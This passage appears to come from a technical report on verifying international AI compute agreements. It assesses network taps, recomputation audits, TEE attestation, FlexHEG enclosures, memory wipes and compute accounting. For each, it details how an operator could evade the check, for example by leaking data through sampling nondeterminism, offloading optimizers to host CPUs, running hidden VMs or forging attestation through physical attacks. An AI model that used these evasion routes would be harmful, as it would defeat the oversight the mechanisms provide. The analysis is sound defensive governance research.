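*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a gateway that addresses both needs. The gateway sits between a data center's network and the outside world. A network tap, a device that copies the signal on a cable, reads all traffic through the gateway and computes hashes of it. Only the hashes go to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. As with weight snapshots, the operator must later produce the data behind any hash the verifier picks.

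Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The hashes travel over optical fiber, and a passive splitter, little more than two strands of glass fused together, gives the operator a copy of what the verifier receives. The operator can repeat the calculation to confirm that the tap has sent out only hashes.

A second part of the gateway removes ways to hide messages in network traffic. A sender can fill some packet fields freely and can also signal through packet timing, so the gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Either party could abuse the choice of random numbers, so both contribute to it. Each commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two.

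The design has not yet been built. A software simulation of it ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center may carry 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built packet-cleaning devices that work at that higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

### Recomputing the outputs

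Hashes prove only that the operator hasn't changed its records. To find out whether the recorded text came from a permitted model, someone has to run that model again. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out how this could work between rival states:

1. The operator keeps a log that says which hashes belong to which job, along with the settings needed to repeat it.
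2. The verifier picks hashes at random.
3. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated room inside its own data center. The room holds at least three separately sourced computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
4. Each system repeats the forward passes and compares its results with the recorded ones.
5. A verdict leaves the room only if the systems agree, and it contains little more than the hashes of any suspicious data.

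Repeating the work requires ordinary AI accelerators, which the verifier can't fully trust. In Cankaya's design, a small secure processor therefore gives the accelerator the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so a sabotaged accelerator can't copy it.

As with chip inspections, random checks are enough. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

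This closes much of the gap that reinforcement learning leaves in a bandwidth limit, because rollouts from an undeclared model won't match when auditors repeat them with the declared weights. An operator that compresses its weight updates to fit under the limit still has to account for them, since the incoming data is also recorded. Cankaya wants nearly everything that leaves the servers to follow from what went in, but lists how far that is possible as an open question, because real network links also carry much traffic unrelated to training or inference.

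Small variations in the model's output remain a problem. A model normally picks each word partly at random, and tiny rounding differences between runs can occasionally change the word even when the repetition is honest. Checks have to tolerate these mismatches, so an operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token with current checking methods. For 200,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens a second, the leak is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days.

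A smaller version of the leak could support reinforcement learning. Suppose 512 governed GPUs serve users with a declared model while another 512 secretly generate rollouts. The first group's answers could carry about 13 KB of hidden data a second, so sending out a batch of 4 million tokens, at 4 bytes each, would take 21 minutes, which matches the length of INTELLECT-2's training rounds. The Oxford design does not limit hidden incoming data, so new weights might arrive disguised as users' files. This assumes that the operator controls every answer and exploits the leak perfectly. The scheme also leaves 512 GPUs with no declared output, which a verifier who compares declared work with the number of chips should notice. Cankaya and colleagues leave that comparison to other mechanisms. They also point to recent software that makes inference repeat exactly, which would shrink the leak toward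 zero.

### Where to put the taps

A tap at the edge of the data center reveals nothing about training that stays inside. An operator could run the whole reference run behind the Oxford gateway, averaging gradients over its internal network and updating the weights on its hosts. The gateway is meant to stop the results from leaving, but the operator might be content to use the model on site.

For inference, Cankaya would therefore draw the boundary around smaller groups, down to pods of a few hundred accelerators. Gradients exchanged between pods would then cross a tap, and the operator could not explain that traffic as inference. If a rule permits some training, as a compute cap does, the boundary has to enclose the whole training cluster, or the taps have to go on the fast links between its GPUs. Those links carry so much data that the taps would probably record only random samples of it.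 Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions about tapping these links, such as whether the light needs amplifying after a splitter diverts part of it, and recommends starting with a demonstration on inference alone. Amodo is studying the same problem and has compared the available kinds of taps for signal loss, reliability and delay.

A tap on a group's network link doesn't cover the host CPUs inside the group, however small the group is. This matters most for a side network, which takes only about 1.5 percent as much arithmetic as the forward pass of the model it's attached to. For eight GPUs at 400 TFLOPS each, that is 48 TFLOPS. A 64-core server CPU with matrix units might sustain 52 TFLOPS, on the optimistic assumption used earlier, and most servers have two CPUs. The GPUs would run a permitted model with unchanged weights, so a verifier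 who recomputed every declared output would find all of them correct. The GPUs' intermediate results would go no farther than the host, and the finished side network would be at most 0.7 GB, small enough to send out in under 12 minutes at 1 MB a second. Nobody has shown that this works for a 70-billion-weight model.

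## Attesting the host CPU and system memory as well as the accelerator

Network taps miss the host CPUs, so a verifier could extend attestation to them and their memory. Each CPU would then have to prove what software it runs.

Cloud companies already sell such proofs as "confidential computing". A customer can run a program on a rented machine in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, asks how far these products could help verify an AI treaty.

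### How a CPU proves what it has loaded

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. A server can run many of them under a control program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the CPU encrypts a protected machine's memory with a key that no software can read, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. It can still observe which parts of memory the machine uses.

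The proof takes five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each CPU a unique secret key and certifies the signing keys that depend on it.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the CPU hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. An outsider requests a report and sends a fresh random number to include in it.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the versions of its own firmware.
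5. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expects.

### Adding the GPU

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with the H100. The GPU has its own secret key, and a protected circuit on the chip measures its firmware. When the virtual machine starts, a program inside it requests a signed report from the GPU and checks it. The CPU and GPU then set up shared encryption keys, so anyone who taps the PCIe link between them sees only encrypted data.

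The two proofs still have to reach the outsider as one. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, combines them. Its startup program collects and checks the GPU's report, then adds the result to the report that the CPU signs. The outsider therefore relies on the CPU's signature for the claim that this GPU serves this virtual machine.

The boundary now contains the GPU and its memory, the link, and the virtual machine's share of the CPU and host memory. An operator could still run the optimizer on the CPU, but the optimizer's code would be part of the measured software. The verifier could reject any virtual machine whose software contains an optimizer, without having to search for 840 GB of optimizer state or interpret PCIe traffic.

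Large models need more than one GPU, but in April 2025 *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues) reported that confidential computing did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. NVIDIA now says that its Vera Rubin rack protects data across all 72 GPUs, their 36 host CPUs and the NVLink connections between them. Because NVIDIA makes both kinds of processor, a verifier would rely on one manufacturer's keys for the whole rack, which is simpler but leaves no independent check. A run on 1,024 GPUs would need 15 such racks and would still have to send gradients between them over an ordinary network.

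### What the protection costs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports that confidential mode slowed inference by less than 7 percent for most language model queries, and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. The GPU still calculates at nearly full speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the CPU.

Training on several GPUs can slow down much more, because they exchange gradients in every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that with four protected GPUs, a step took 8 times as long on average and 41.6 times in the worst case. Newer GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, and NVIDIA claims nearly the same speed as without encryption, so the older figures may be a poor guide to a Vera Rubin rack. In any case, the slowdown matters only under a rule that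 permits some training.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, roughly estimate that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations require it and 20 percent with high-level political support. The added cost of protected inference on H100s falls near the middle of that range.

The check on the software prevents the operator from offloading the update, which encryption alone would not do because it slows transfers too little. When NVIDIA introduced the confidential mode, it gave a speed of about 4 GB a second for encrypted transfers between the CPU and an H100. At that speed, each GPU in the reference run would need 34 milliseconds to send its gradients and another 34 to receive new weights, which together is less than 2 percent of a step. Even if eight GPUs shared the 4 GB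 a second, the transfers would add about 13 percent to the step time.

### What remains outside

Some server components will stay outside the boundary, and some are more useful to an operator than others. Solid-state drives and plug-in memory can store the optimizer state but can't update it. If the virtual machine encrypts data before writing it to these devices, they hold only ciphertext, and the update still has to run on an attested processor.

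A network card with its own processor is more useful. In the reference run, a host's share of the update moves about 17.5 GB through memory in each step. A card that reads and writes its memory at only 20 GB a second would finish in 0.9 seconds, well within the 4.1-second step. CPUs in another server or a second, unprotected virtual machine on the same host would be faster still.

But each of these processors would need the gradients in readable form. Software inside the boundary could keep readable gradients from reaching them by never computing gradients or, if it does train, by encrypting everything it sends. The boundary therefore doesn't have to contain every component, as long as the software inside it controls what data leaves.

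A harder problem is that attestation covers only the virtual machines the operator chooses to show. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start another virtual machine that runs a different model or has no monitoring at all. If an operator with 10,000 GPUs kept 1 percent of them for such machines, those GPUs, at $10^{15}$ FLOP a second each, could reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit of MIRI's draft treaty in about 100 days. At the reference run's speed per GPU, they would take 289 days. Monfared and colleagues similarly object that the confidential mode does not guarantee an account of how the hardware spends its time.

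A verifier with a complete list of GPUs could demand a report from each one showing that it belongs to an approved virtual machine. As with weight snapshots, the requests would have to come at random times. A GPU that spends half its time on hidden work would fail half of them if it had no time to switch back before answering.

### Who approves the software

Confidential computing assumes that the customer distrusts the operator. The customer writes the program or has reason to trust it, and uses attestation to confirm that the operator hasn't changed it. In verification, the operator is the suspect and may have written the program. A valid attestation report shows only that the program is running unaltered, so someone must separately establish that the program doesn't train a model.

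PyTorch can train models as well as run them, so approving all of it would allow the training that a ban forbids. A verifier would have to insist on a small, fixed package that can only serve models. Gloria Z suggests including little more than the core of the operating system, a startup program and the application, because every extra feature gives an operator another way to change the system after the measurement. The measurement must also include the settings. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service and stressed that unmeasured settings could change what the measured software does.

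How much offloading this prevents depends on what the package allows:

| Route | What the approved software must do |
|---|---|
| Weight update on the host | Contain no backward pass or optimizer |
| Backward pass on hidden hardware | Keep activations inside the boundary |
| Side network on the host or elsewhere | Keep all intermediate results inside the boundary |
| Updates in reinforcement learning on hidden hardware | Load only weights whose hash the verifier has approved |

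A package that met all four conditions would close every route that uses a governed chip. None of the monitors discussed so far does this alone. The fourth condition would require a new approval whenever a company changed its model, which would block the constant updates that reinforcement learning requires.

Researchers who write their own code could not use such a package, and it would not suit a compute cap, which allows some training. For that case, Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use protected CPU software to create a credible record of how a developer trained a model.

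The verifier must also be able to review the package. AI companies treat their inference software as a trade secret, and even a reviewer with full access may miss a bug that lets an operator replace the program after startup. The review is worth little unless the reviewer can show that the published code produces exactly the measured program. Gloria Z says software that anyone can rebuild identically is still uncommon.

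Privacy features can hinder verification. Petrie and Aarne consider plugging a monitoring device into a spare PCIe slot, from which it could read the GPU's memory. But NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks outside devices from reading that memory, so NVIDIA might have to change the mode before this would work.

### Physical attacks and TEE.fail

All of this depends on the signing keys staying secret. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, showed that an attacker with physical access to the connection between a CPU and its memory could defeat the attestation of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker could then produce a valid report for software that the CPU was not running. The attack also undermined trust in NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without breaking into the GPU itself, because the outsider relies on the CPU to confirm which GPU it is using.

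Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not consider this a product failure, because they exclude such physical attacks from their threat models. Monfared and colleagues cite NVIDIA's exclusion as a reason not to build governance on its confidential mode. The exclusion is reasonable for cloud customers, because a cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect, and the most likely attacker is a remote intruder or a single dishonest employee.

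The exclusion is much more serious when the operator is the suspect. The operator owns the servers, employs the guards and can practice on spare machines for as long as it likes. Gloria Z calls this type of attack relatively easy for a party to an international treaty. A government may also have influence over a chip manufacturer, and anyone who obtains a signing key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports without having the chip.

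Attestation would still catch an operator that controls only the software. It could also work for a domestic regulator whose inspectors can visit without warning, since an employee who tampers with hundreds of servers risks exposure. But a signed report from an unguarded server is weak evidence between rival states.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test other hardware for checking the host. A separate module would start before the host, verify the firmware of the server's components and sign readings of the server's power use. Over 18 months, one group would build the system and another would try to break it. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent. An estimate that was 10 percent too low could miss the work of about 100 of the reference run's GPUs.

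### Sealing the accelerator in an enclosure

A verifier could guard against physical access by sealing the hardware. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) proposal would put each AI chip in a secure enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record, encrypt or block it. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open so that rival states can examine it for hidden functions.

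If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne argue that verification alone only requires the enclosure to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open many enclosures without inspectors finding out. A guarantee about future use requires the stronger response, because an operator who has decided to leave a treaty no longer cares about leaving traces.

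The enclosure does not contain the host CPU, but the guarantee processor controls the data that the CPU would need to run an offloaded optimizer. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting model weights whenever they leave the enclosure, so that only selected FlexHEG devices can read them. Encrypting gradients and activations the same way would let the host store them but not compute on them. Unlike a cap on the host link, this would still let an honest operator keep attention caches in host memory, because the GPU would decrypt them when they return.

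Nobody has tested FlexHEG against offloading, and this protection does not cover text. Answers have to leave the enclosure in readable form, so a hidden trainer could still receive rollouts. The guarantee processor would have to keep the trainer's updated weights from coming back in by refusing any weights the verifier had not approved. It would also have to limit how much data leaves as text, or the operator could send out gradients labeled as answers.

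Time is the main obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to build the functions into all leading chips, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. Adding parts to existing servers, such as a replacement network card that acts as the guarantee processor, would be faster. But an operator could separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one.

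In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported work on an early prototype made from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements.

### Guarding the building and distrusting every chip

Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any components, in a way that is nearly invisible even under an electron microscope. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem, and after three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust, they had succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

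His design therefore relies on guards, cameras and sensors to continuously monitor who enters a data center, which devices they touch and whether servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would examine random samples of simple parts, such as optical splitters, but would not have to certify the inside of any processor. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

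Such inspections could reveal an extra accelerator or an undeclared cable in a server, but not an optimizer running on the host CPU, because the CPU is supposed to be there. To detect the optimizer, the verifier has to account for what the server stores in memory and what it computes.

### Wiping the memory

A memory wipe removes anything a hidden run has stored. The verifier makes the server fill its memory with random-looking data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. A server that kept something else in those locations can't return the correct data in time.

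Suppose the operator leaves a fraction $p$ of the memory unwiped. The chance that $n$ random checks all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. A server with eight H100s and 2 TB of host memory has 2.64 TB in all, which gives the following requirements:

| What the operator tries to keep | Size | Share of memory | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights of the reference model | 140 GB | 5.3% | 55 |
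| One host's share of the optimizer state | 6.6 GB | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| Side network | 0.7 GB | 0.027% | 11,300 |

Sending the random data over a network would take hours for a full rack, so Amodo's *Memory Wipes* has each server generate its own. The server starts from a short code and computes a long series of hashes, each of which depends on earlier ones. The verifier can repeat the calculation for the locations it plans to check. The server can't discard a value and recreate it on demand, because that would take more hashes than the time limit allows.

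This protection made the first version very slow. To fill 130 GiB, the server had to compute about 2,000 times as many hashes as it stored, which would have taken 61 hours. Amodo then divided the memory into smaller blocks. With a time limit of 1 millisecond, a cheating CPU could compute about 40,900 hashes before it had to answer, so each block only had to be deep enough to require 65,536 hashes.

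Amodo first wiped a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, overwriting more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive. It then measured hashing speeds on a server with H200 GPUs. From these speeds, it estimates that wiping the GPU and host memory of one tray in NVIDIA's GB200 rack would take 43 minutes. Its engineers expect that less than 1 GiB per system would escape the wipe, mainly the space used by the operating system and drivers. The weights or the optimizer state would not fit in that space, but a 0.7 GB side network could.

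Drives are much slower. A drive advertised at 4,000 MB a second averaged only 160 MiB a second when Amodo filled it completely. Wiping the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 tray could therefore take more than a day. If the wipe skipped the drives, each host in the reference run could save its 8.75 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state on one and resume within seconds. Amodo is considering data centers that keep storage apart from the servers, which might let inspectors disconnect the storage during a wipe.

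All connected machines must also wipe at the same time, because a 1-millisecond limit would let a server fetch the missing data from a neighbor hundreds of times. Shorter limits might prevent this. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. He knows of no demonstration that a verifier can distinguish the two over a network.

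If servers had no drives, a 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3 percent of their working time. With network traffic limited to 1 MB a second, a hidden trainer would need 39 hours to resend the reference model, which is longer than the time between wipes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would cut the transfer to less than 10 hours and leave the server 13 hours a day for generating rollouts. The verifier would then have to wipe the servers more often, and at 43 minutes each, the wipes would soon take up much of the day.

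### Accounting for the computation

A verifier could also try to show that the chips had no time for hidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator documents its permitted work until too few unexplained operations remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues add that such an account would limit the computation available for faking a record.

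For idle chips, the puzzles that Monfared and colleagues tested can serve as proof of work. The verifier sends puzzles repeatedly, averages the response times and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The precision depends on the type of puzzle. In a hash search, the GPU tries inputs until one succeeds, so solution times vary as widely as waiting times for a lucky draw. Suppose hidden work lengthens the average by 5 percent, and the verifier accepts a 5 percent risk of each kind of error. It then needs

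$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\,(1+1.05)}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}500$$

puzzles, or three days' worth at one a minute. Matrix multiplications always take the same amount of work, so their timing varies far less and the verifier would need fewer of them.

For chips that serve users, the verifier would instead have to rerun samples of the declared work and estimate how much of each chip it occupied. Counting operations is a poor way to estimate this. The reference run uses 40 percent of its GPUs' peak speed, and a GPU that generates text at a fifth of that rate uses only 8 percent, so 92 percent of its possible operations would be unexplained even if the operator had declared all of its work.

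Training has a similar gap if the rules permit it. An operator could claim that its GPUs recompute all activations, which raises the arithmetic from $6N$ to $8N$ FLOP per token, and use the extra $2N$, a quarter of the claimed total, for something else. Cankaya instead proposes simulating how the declared work fills a chip's memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic units, and comparing the result with the number of tokens the chip produced. He reports that others are working on this approach but have not yet published it.

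Even a precise account of the GPUs would miss an optimizer running on the host. The update would keep the CPU's memory busy for only 1 to 3 percent of each step, so a verifier would need to know the host's normal activity to within about 1 percent. Checking memory for the 6.6 GB of optimizer state is more promising, because the state has to stay somewhere between steps.
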